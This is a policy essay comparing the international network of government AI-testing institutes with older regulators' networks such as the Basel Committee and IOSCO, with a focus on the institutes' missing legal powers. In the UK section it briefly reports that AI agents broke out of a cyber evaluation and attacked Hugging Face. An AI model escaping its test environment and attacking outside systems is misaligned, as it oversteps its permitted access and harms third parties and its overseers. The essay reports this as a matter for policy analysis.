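# Why older regulators' networks are an imperfect precedent for cooperation on testing frontier AI

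## What are AI institutes, and which older networks are they compared with?

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops the methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members or the companies whose models they test.

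Supporters of cooperation on testing frontier AI often compare it with older arrangements among regulators. For decades, bank supervisors, securities regulators, medicines agencies and nuclear safety authorities have agreed common standards or exchanged confidential information across borders, mostly without a treaty. A regulators' network is a standing arrangement of this kind, run by national regulators rather than foreign ministries. Supporters reason that if officials could write shared rules for bank capital this way, they can write shared tests for AI. How good the comparison is depends on whether AI institutes have the same things to work with as the older networks did.

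### What an AI institute does

The model for AI institutes is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The body has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026.

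Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three have technical staff inside government, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does much of the same work but also enforces the AI Act.

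The institutes were small when the Network began. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put typical budgets at around $10 million a year and typical staffs at 20 to 30 people. It put the UK's budget much higher, at about £50 million a year. Some governments had placed their institute in a ministry or standards agency, while Singapore's was part of a university. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one.

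Most of the institutes' work involves evaluations. In an evaluation, staff give a model a set of tasks and record what it can do, or will do, in an area of risk such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, while there is still time to change it or its safeguards. The most important models here are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

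In a typical pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. The institute chooses a question, such as whether the model could help an untrained person break into a computer network, and picks tasks that help answer it. Its engineers build or borrow a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. They then try different prompts and settings to find the most the model can do, a process called elicitation. Finally, they score the results, check transcripts for faults in the test, and tell the developer what they found. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the UK and US institutes tested together in 2024.

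Some tests are simple sets of exam questions. DualChem, which Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a given protein. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop, the models answered roughly half the questions correctly, the best answered about two-thirds correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

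### How the Network came about

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Germany and Italy signed it, but when the US government announced the founding members that September, the list included Kenya and covered Germany and Italy only through the EU.

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, issued at the time under its original name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), describes the members as "technical organisations" and sets four priorities: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common best practices for testing, finding shared ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at all levels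 of development. Each priority carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement doesn't commit any member to use a common test or accept another member's result, and it sets up no secretariat or voting procedure. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network was "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as an entity in itself, and this was still true after the launch.

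In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and changed the Network's focus, replacing "Safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift towards rigorous and comparable ways of measuring what AI systems can do. It also reports that the UK became Network Coordinator, to support coordination and guide work on shared methods. In February 2026 UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what members had agreed on so far, for instance that evaluators should fix their objective before they start and report each evaluation separately. It also listed open questions, including how much of a test's method is safe to publish.

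The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed a first best practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the founding. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have meanwhile founded institutes, as CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* notes, but none of the four has its own seat in the Network.

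### The older networks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of ten large economies founded it in 1974. It is best known for the Basel Accords, three successive standards on how much capital a bank must hold against its risks (Basel I in 1988, Basel II in 2004, Basel III from 2010). International trade and investment rely mainly on binding treaties. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that banking regulation instead works chiefly through national law and "soft law", meaning international standards without legal force of their own.

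The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) plays a similar role for stock and bond markets. Its members are national securities regulators, who agree on common principles. Since 2002, a multilateral memorandum of understanding has allowed them to ask one another for bank and trading records during investigations.

Drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States started the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) in 1990. It writes guidelines on how to show that a medicine is safe, effective and well made. Its common format for applications lets a company send largely the same dossier to several agencies, each of which still makes its own decision.

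Nuclear regulators have cooperated most closely on new reactor designs. Under the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, which began in 2006 on the initiative of the US and French regulators, regulators reviewing the same new design pooled their technical assessments, but each made its own licensing decision. The programme differs from the treaty-based safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

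### The argument from precedent

Three think-tank papers make a detailed case for the Network, and each cites a different historical precedent. CSIS is concerned that a company might have to prove its product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions. The Network could supply common metrics, and each government would then decide how strict its own requirements should be. The CSIS paper's precedent is a domestic agency, the US road safety regulator NHTSA, whose crash tests and five-star ratings became an industry standard.

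In the Brookings Institution paper *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue against a central body like the IAEA. They think bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow such a body down, and that many overlapping networks can adapt faster. They hope the networks will lead to mutual recognition, in which one institute accepts another's work instead of repeating it. Their historical model is the internet, where the nonprofit ICANN manages domain names with little government involvement.

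Adan and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), come closer to the financial regulators. They point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as a model for tiered membership and for the secure exchange of information. (The secure channel between national financial intelligence units in fact belongs to a separate body, the Egmont Group.)

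Others cite the bank supervisors directly. In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, called for a global response to AI in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). According to Verdict, he recommended financial regulation as a blueprint. A Microsoft report on institutional analogies for AI has a chapter on Basel and its sister bodies, alongside civil aviation and the IAEA. *Scaling and sustaining standards* is a case study of the Basel Accords for people who want something similar in AI, and its first lesson is the need for continuous consensus.

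*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) still uses the analogy, taking six mechanisms from Basel III and designing an AI counterpart for each. Under Basel III, for example, supervisors look at how far credit has outgrown the economy when they decide whether banks should build up extra capital. The paper proposes a "Capability Surge Index" as a similar public reference point, which would track how fast frontier models are improving. A coordinating body would have to respond to the index openly but could still use its own judgement.

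The argument is that AI products cross borders, so diverging national tests burden developers and tempt them to move to wherever standards are weakest, a risk that *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) calls regulatory arbitrage. A treaty would take years, but specialists in the relevant agencies can agree on methods much sooner, and governments can then write those methods into their own rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that if the institutes agree on best practice for an evaluation and then implement it at home, "that would be a standard". Bank supervisors and medicines agencies did something like this without a treaty, so, on this argument, AI institutes can too.

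In the modest version of the argument, the institutes agree on how to test. In the ambitious version, they also rely on each other's results, so that a model tested by one institute gains credibility with all the others, as The Future Society puts it in *Safer together*. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists mutual recognition of risk assessments among the institutes' purposes in forming the Network. The Network's mission statement does not mention mutual recognition, and the closest it comes is a plan to share results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate.

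The companies under test would benefit from either version, since running one set of tests costs less than running ten. Microsoft helped pay for the CSIS paper and donates to Brookings, as the papers disclose. This funding helps explain why so much of the case concerns costs and trade, though it is not a reason to reject the argument.

### What the inference needs

We can learn about AI institutes from the older networks' record only if the institutes share the features that let those networks work. Four features matter most, and the supporters have raised doubts about several of them. Mutual recognition depends on all four much more than an agreed guide to testing does.

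For a network's standards to take effect, its members need legal power at home. A Basel standard binds no bank until a national regulator applies it using its statutory authority, which is the power under legislation to demand information, set binding rules, or block or penalise a product or firm. The claim that agreed best practice "would be a standard" already assumes that institutes have this authority, because it refers to them implementing the practice in their domestic regulatory regimes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published before any institute existed, also warned that someone may have to monitor compliance where states have reason to undercut each other.

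A product also has to stay the same while several parties evaluate it. A new medicine application covers one specified product, and a joint reactor review covers one design. A single AI product name can refer to several checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. Kerry and colleagues call AI models "moving targets" and say their capabilities can grow after release, when third parties train them further.

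If two institutes test the same version of a model and get different results because one has better testing software or worked harder to draw out the model's abilities, neither can safely rely on the other's results. Even if they agree, both might be using a test that lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. Adan and colleagues concede that evaluation is far from a solved problem and that nobody knows how well test results carry over to the real world.

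Lastly, governments have to let information cross borders. A developer answers chiefly to one home state, and that state's institute is likely to learn things about a model that others cannot. CSIS notes that the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive details about models. Adan and colleagues expect governments to hold back results that touch on national security, and companies to be less willing to offer voluntary access if they know the findings will be shared abroad. But governments also have reasons to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* argues that by sharing standards and the evidence behind them, the two leading institutes would spare their own companies conflicting demands.

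## How did legal powers at home make regulators' networks work?

The Basel Committee cannot give banks orders. Its *Charter* gives it no "formal supranational authority", and its decisions "do not have legal force". Yet banks around the world hold the capital its standards specify, and countries with no seat on the Committee have widely adopted those standards too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out.

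The Committee's standards get their force from its members, which send officials senior enough to commit their institutions. The Committee decides by consensus. Each member agrees to write the standard into domestic rules by a set date, using its own legal rule-making process, and to let other members review the result. A bank in Chicago, for example, answers to an American supervisor acting under American law. Through the Committee, supervisors agree to use their powers in much the same way at about the same time.

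Domestic law also helped the networks in ways that have little to do with common standards. It let regulators collect evidence for colleagues abroad, and it determined whether they could share confidential material or skip an inspection that someone else had already done.

### Getting records for a foreign regulator

Suppose someone buys shares in an American company just before a takeover, through a broker in another country. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can see the trades but not who the buyer is, and the foreign broker has no duty to tell it. The SEC therefore asks the regulator in the broker's country, which orders the broker to produce the account records and passes them on. If that regulator has no power to order this, or can do so only when someone has broken its own country's law, the request fails however well the two agencies get on.

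*The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Pierre-Hugues Verdier, 2013) describes the SEC's early fear that firms would escape US rules on fraud and insider trading by operating from countries whose authorities could not or would not help. The SEC signed memoranda of understanding with foreign regulators, and through IOSCO it helped them obtain the legal authority to assist. American law also had to change, and in 1988 Congress allowed the SEC to use its investigative powers on behalf of a foreign regulator, even if nobody had broken American law.

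Before an agency could sign IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of 2002, IOSCO checked that it had the domestic legal powers to answer requests. An agency that lacked any of these powers had a reason to ask its legislature for them. In *Governing International Securities Markets*, a study of four IOSCO standards from 1991 to 2010, Kempthorne counts national legislatures, states and the regulators' network itself among the actors that created and strengthened those standards.

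Regulators used the arrangement heavily. Annual requests for assistance rose from 520 in 2006 to 2,374 in 2012, according to IOSCO figures reported by The Bahamas Investor. By then or soon afterwards, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed the arrangement. The SEC made 605 requests to foreign authorities in its 2010 financial year and answered 457 from them, according to Verdier.

However, a study of the SEC's memoranda, which its author summarised for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), found that bilateral agreements made no discernible difference to the probability of SEC enforcement. The author saw more potential in IOSCO's memorandum, which can create new capabilities such as freezing assets abroad. This fits the view that a promise to cooperate achieves little without the legal capacity to keep it. The finding isn't conclusive, since some partners may already have been helping the SEC informally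 before they signed.

Bank supervisors face a similar problem with inspections. Under the Basel Concordat, an informal 1975 agreement, a bank's home country is mainly responsible for supervising its solvency and that of its foreign branches. The home supervisor can do this only if someone has the power to examine the whole group's books. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank that collapsed in 1991, had avoided effective supervision of its whole group for years.

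### From the 1988 Basel Accord to an order against a bank

The first Basel Accord was a response to the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s, which left many international banks with too little capital. Capital mostly means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. American and British regulators wanted stricter requirements, but they feared that their banks would lose business to foreign rivals if other countries didn't tighten theirs too. The Accord therefore aimed to make banks sounder and to reduce competitive inequality between banks in different countries, according to its text as quoted by the Cato Institute.

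The Accord set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8%. A risk weight is a percentage that scales an asset up or down according to how risky regulators consider it. For a single loan:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

An ordinary loan of 100 to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed 8 of capital. A home mortgage of 100 had a weight of 50%, so the bank needed 4. A bank with both had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed 12 of capital.

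Now suppose that losses reduce this bank's capital to 10.5. Its ratio falls to 10.5 divided by 150, or 7%, which is below the standard. Nobody in Basel can force it to restore its capital. In the United States, however, the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 had already required federal bank regulators to set minimum capital levels and let them issue court-enforceable directives to banks that fell short. In 1989 the regulators wrote the Accord's ratio and weights into their own capital rules. Under a 1991 statute and the rules that followed it, a bank below 8% had to submit a plan for restoring its capital and accept limits on its growth.

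The supervisor could now demand that the bank either raise another 1.5 from shareholders or cut its risk-weighted assets to 131.25, for example by selling 18.75 of company loans and keeping the proceeds in cash, which had a weight of zero. If the bank did neither, it would face a legally enforceable order and might also be fined. The capital requirement came from Basel, but the supervisor relied on American law to make the bank meet it.

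The European Community took a different legal route, adopting directives in 1989 that obliged its member states to put equivalent requirements into national law. But in most of the countries that negotiated the Accord, bank supervision already had a statutory basis, and regulators could often carry out the Committee's early agreements without new legislation. They could therefore implement an informal agreement much faster than if each country had first needed to create a regulator.

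### Sharing secrets and relying on another country's inspectors

Sharing a file is a fairly small commitment for a regulator. Accepting a foreign inspection is a larger one, because the regulator doesn't inspect the factory itself and will have to answer for that decision if patients are harmed.

The European Union and the United States first tried to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories under a 1998 mutual recognition agreement, but the part on pharmaceuticals never came fully into operation, and both sides kept inspecting many of the same plants. In November 2017, a new annex on good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines of consistent quality, replaced that part.

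Under the annex, each side recognised the other's regulators only after assessing their legal framework and how their inspectors worked. To count as capable, an authority needed, among other things, the legal power to inspect plants against a manufacturing standard, enough qualified inspectors, and the means to protect the public from poor-quality drugs. The European Commission approved the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mid-2017. The FDA assessed the EU countries one at a time. It recognised eight at the start and finished assessing the last of the then 28 in July 2019.

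The FDA also needed legal authority to recognise inspections by capable foreign agencies, which Congress had granted in 2012. Because inspection reports contain trade secrets, the two sides also had to sign a confidentiality commitment, in August 2017, before the FDA could give EU regulators complete reports. With these in place, if French inspectors approve a drug plant in Lyon, the FDA can read their report and send its own team somewhere riskier. It can still inspect the plant itself, and it still decides whether Americans may buy the drug.

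Securities regulators also needed protection for secrets. A 1990 US law allowed the SEC to withhold certain records from the public if a foreign regulator had supplied them and disclosure would break the law in that regulator's country. Without this rule, foreign regulators might reasonably have refused to share those records.

The inspection annex is part of a binding international agreement, so it does not show that informal cooperation is enough. Regulators exchanged evidence and wrote common standards without a treaty, but when they agreed in the annex to rely on each other's work, they had a treaty as well as domestic powers. This is a problem for the ambitious version of the AI proposal, in which institutes without regulatory powers would rely on each other's test results.

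Nuclear safety also has a treaty, and it deals directly with domestic powers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each party to have a system of licensing, inspection and enforcement for nuclear installations. Each party must prohibit operation without a licence, provide for suspending or withdrawing licences, and give its regulator adequate authority, staff and money. The convention has no penalties for a state that falls short, and other parties can only question its reports at review meetings. Still, the convention helps to explain why regulators could pool their reviews of new reactor designs under the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme. A company that wanted to build a reactor needed a licence from each country concerned, so it had a strong reason to answer the regulators' questions.

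### Why powers at home are not enough

Regulators with strong powers also answer to legislators and industries at home. Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), an influential critique of regulators' networks, starts from this point. Verdier argues that networks do well when countries want much the same thing and none of them gains by cheating, as when they help each other with fraud investigations. He expects networks to struggle when either condition is missing.

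Regulators' networks can have trouble resolving distributional conflicts. Bank supervisors may all want a common standard, but one version suits American banks and another suits Japanese banks. Trade negotiators can sometimes settle such a dispute by making a concession on another issue. Supervisors usually can't, because they have authority only over banking. They may end up weakening the standard until nobody objects, or accepting the version a powerful country prefers.

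The other problem is enforcement. Once other countries have raised their capital requirements, a regulator can help its own banks by quietly letting them hold less capital. The banks become more profitable, and other people bear some of the cost if one fails. Every regulator faces the same temptation, and a network has no way to punish those that give in. Verdier therefore expects such agreements to break down over time.

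He tested the theory on the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the International Competition Network, which brings together antitrust authorities. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), he says the Committee's 1988 Accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Committee could do little to stop this. Cooperation against securities fraud worked well among developed markets but much less well with offshore financial centres, some of which attract business because their rules are lax. Powerful countries had to put pressure on these centres through other bodies.

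Verdier's three case studies can't establish how often networks fail, but the problems he found are more telling because he chose networks widely regarded as successes. In a broader 2013 article, he concluded that financial regulators had largely succeeded in helping each other with enforcement and in removing differences between national rules that got in the way of international business. They had done badly at improving regulation in unwilling countries, keeping safety requirements high, and making promises that would hold in a crisis.

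Bank failures show how domestic powers can work against cooperation. When a foreign bank with an American branch fails, US authorities use its US assets to pay that branch's creditors first. Most other countries also give priority to local claims in some way. Most commentators think it would be more efficient to wind up an international bank in a single proceeding that treats creditors alike wherever they live. But regulators know their counterparts will be under enormous pressure to keep whatever assets they can reach, so they don't believe promises to hand them over.

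The same worries about competition still affect the Basel standards. According to Christie's *Basel Under Siege*, European lenders in 2025 wanted the EU to move slowly on the latest rules because they feared deregulation in the United States. American bankers made the same argument about Europe. The UK had decided to delay one major element of the rules.

A defender of networks answered Verdier on the same blog, in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). The defender pointed out that treaties and international courts often disappoint too, so the failures of networks prove little unless we compare them with the alternatives, and argued that coordination is valuable even when everyone involved expects to gain from it. But the defender conceded that the Basel Committee and IOSCO did little in the financial crisis then under way, and that the G20 governments led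 the response. The reply is a good defence of networks as institutions, but it doesn't offer another explanation of how a network could make a reluctant member comply.

Domestic institutions also seem to affect which countries join a network. In *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, Bach and Newman (2014) analyzed an original dataset on cooperation among securities and insurance regulators. They found that, all else equal, jurisdictions with independent regulatory agencies were much more likely to belong to the relevant network, as were those where the industry made up a large share of the economy.

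These findings are correlations, and they concern membership rather than compliance. An agency can also be independent of ministers and still lack the authority to demand a company's records. But the findings support the more general point that a network depends on how its members are set up at home.

### Could peer pressure and markets do the work instead?

The spread of the 1988 Accord is the best evidence that legal powers matter less than this account implies. Only the G10 countries, Luxembourg and Switzerland negotiated it. Bryce Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, even though it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had made a systematic political effort to spread it. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing the standard, and banks wanted to meet it.

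Statistical studies support this. *Compliance with International Soft Law* looked at 107 countries and found that market forces partly explained which of them implemented the Accord. Democracies were also consistently more likely to implement it, which suggests that domestic politics mattered too. For securities, *Network Relationships and Standard Adoption* (Van der Heijden and Schalk, 2019) followed the relationships among 109 regulators from 2002 to 2015. Using a statistical model of how a network and its members' choices develop over time, it found that adoption of IOSCO's memorandum spread between agencies with ties to one another.

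Outside pressure is probably a large part of why countries adopt standards, but a country can adopt a standard without applying it. In *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, Chey (2006) examined compliance with the Accord in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. Chey distinguished "cosmetic" compliance, where banks meet the letter of the rules with their regulator's help, from real compliance, which serves the rules' purpose. All three countries formally complied for most of the period, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Taiwan achieved a high degree of real compliance only in the early 1990s, and South Korea only in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

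Chey found that markets and pressure from other countries helped bring about formal compliance in all three countries but could not secure real compliance. That took domestic enforcement, and its success depended partly on how independent the regulator was and whether the authorities could cope with banks that failed the test. Three countries are a small sample, but the study measures real compliance, which the larger studies leave out.

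Verdier gives a reason to expect this result. Governments impose capital requirements because banks and their investors would otherwise choose to hold too little capital. Shareholders gain from higher profits in good years, while deposit insurance and bailouts cover part of the losses in bad ones. The rule would be unnecessary if investors reliably punished banks for holding too little capital. Investors may well sell a bank's shares when it breaches the requirement, but often because they expect the supervisor to intervene, so even this market pressure depends on legal power.

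He also points to the large American investment banks before 2008. They faced looser capital rules than commercial banks and no overall limit on borrowing, and they borrowed much more heavily. During the financial crisis, all of them failed, merged or needed a government rescue. This evidence is weaker than the argument, since investment banks differed from commercial banks in other ways, but it suggests that markets would not have enforced a prudent limit on their own.

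The evidence from securities regulation is compatible with both views. An agency may sign IOSCO's memorandum because its peers have, but it must first show that it has the legal authority to answer requests. In this case, peer pressure works by getting countries to create legal powers or use the ones they have.

Market pressure works better for standards that save companies money. International accounting rules let a company prepare one set of accounts for investors in several countries, and IOSCO's common disclosure form did something similar for companies selling shares abroad. Large firms supported both, so regulators had little need to force them. AI developers would have the same reason to welcome common tests, but much less reason to welcome a result that delayed a release. A regulator with the power to block a product can act on such a result without the developer's support.

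## What legal powers do AI institutes have?

Of the Network's ten members, only the European Union takes part through a body with powers like those of a bank supervisor or a medicines agency. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can order a developer to supply information, evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees, take the model off the European market and fine the company. The other institutes test what developers choose to show them. South Korea's science ministry has some legal powers over AI companies, but the country's AI institute does not.

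Powers over frontier developers, early December 2026 ("none known" means that no law granting the power has come to light):

| Member | Institute and where it sits | Demand a model | Compel information | Block or withdraw a model | Fine a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, a government research body | No | No | No | No |
| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | No | No | No | No |
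| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research institute | None known | Ministry only | Ministry only, by ordering a firm to stop or correct a breach | Ministry only, up to 30 million won |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a government IT agency | None known | None known | None known | None known |
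| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal innovation department | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| France | INESIA, a grouping of existing state bodies | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | None known | None known | None known | None known |
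| Kenya | No dedicated institute known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has an international reputation for its testing but no legal power over the developers whose models it tests. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that it relies on the goodwill of the leading labs, and that only legislation could change this. Its funding is more secure than its legal position. CFG's 2024 think-tank survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, reported more than £100 million of initial investment and a commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030.

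In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary access. By early 2025, according to the campaign group ControlAI, the government had promised to turn UK AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. It has not yet done so.

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Earlier that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the government's approach might eventually include legislation, but that UK AISI already received recent frontier models before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that Britain still had no plan for mandatory testing.

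Narayan went further on 12 October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, his main legislative proposal was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that this included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack.

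Some members of the Lords want more than this. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to the same bill that concern statutory powers for UK AISI. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government was rejecting in October.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then made a much broader demand in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The report lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Under the committee's proposals, as described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety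 claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release, and suspend a service that nobody can adequately control. The government doesn't have to accept these proposals.

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from UK AISI. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks were acceptable. If Parliament agreed, Britain would have a regulator with statutory authority over frontier models, but UK AISI, a separate body, would still represent Britain in the Network.

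A British law would also have limited reach. As the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all. Bank supervisors eased a similar difficulty with foreign banks by leaving much of the work to the supervisor in the bank's home country. For most frontier models that Britain is likely to test before release, the home country is the United States.

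### The United States

The US government briefly required developers to report on their models. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, an old law on industrial mobilisation, to demand safety test results from companies training the largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can't place new duties on private companies unless Congress has already provided the authority.

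The process starts with a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners.

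The framework sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still comply. The period comes before release to trusted partners rather than to the public, so officials may have some extra time before general release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISSI could still examine it under a separate agreement.

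The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create one.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected a draft in May that gave the government up to 90 days of voluntary access to frontier models, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order he signed reduced the period to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reported.

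The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of this process, rather than CAISSI. They have to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISSI's parent agency, but the May draft did not require even that. The news service CNA reports that CAISSI has a role in the administration's testing framework, but the NSA decides which models the framework covers.

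### CAISSI's agreements, money and independence

CAISI's access to models comes from agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the agreements let government staff assess models before release, test them again afterwards and work in classified settings. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. They therefore depend on the priorities of the government in office as well as on the developers.

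Most of the companies concerned are American, but the US centre is small for this job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISSI also has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent agency has served as acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark came out in October through a partnership with the centre, but it was published by Scale.

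Control over CAISSI's staff has moved towards the White House. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

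These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. An administration official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry.

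A body close to the president may have both more influence and less freedom to publish bad news. Bach and Newman found that countries with independent regulators were more likely to join regulators' networks, which makes the loss of distance from the president more worrying for the Network. A foreign institute deciding whether to rely on CAISSI's results would want to know who can change them. Moving staff to the White House doesn't give them new authority over companies. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials he has chosen to lead on AI, has no statutory authority of its own, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

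### What the American bills would compel

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace consent with legal duties. The American AI Security Act goes furthest on testing before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. They would have to do so again before deploying a substantially modified version.

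Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government failed to finish on time. The bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

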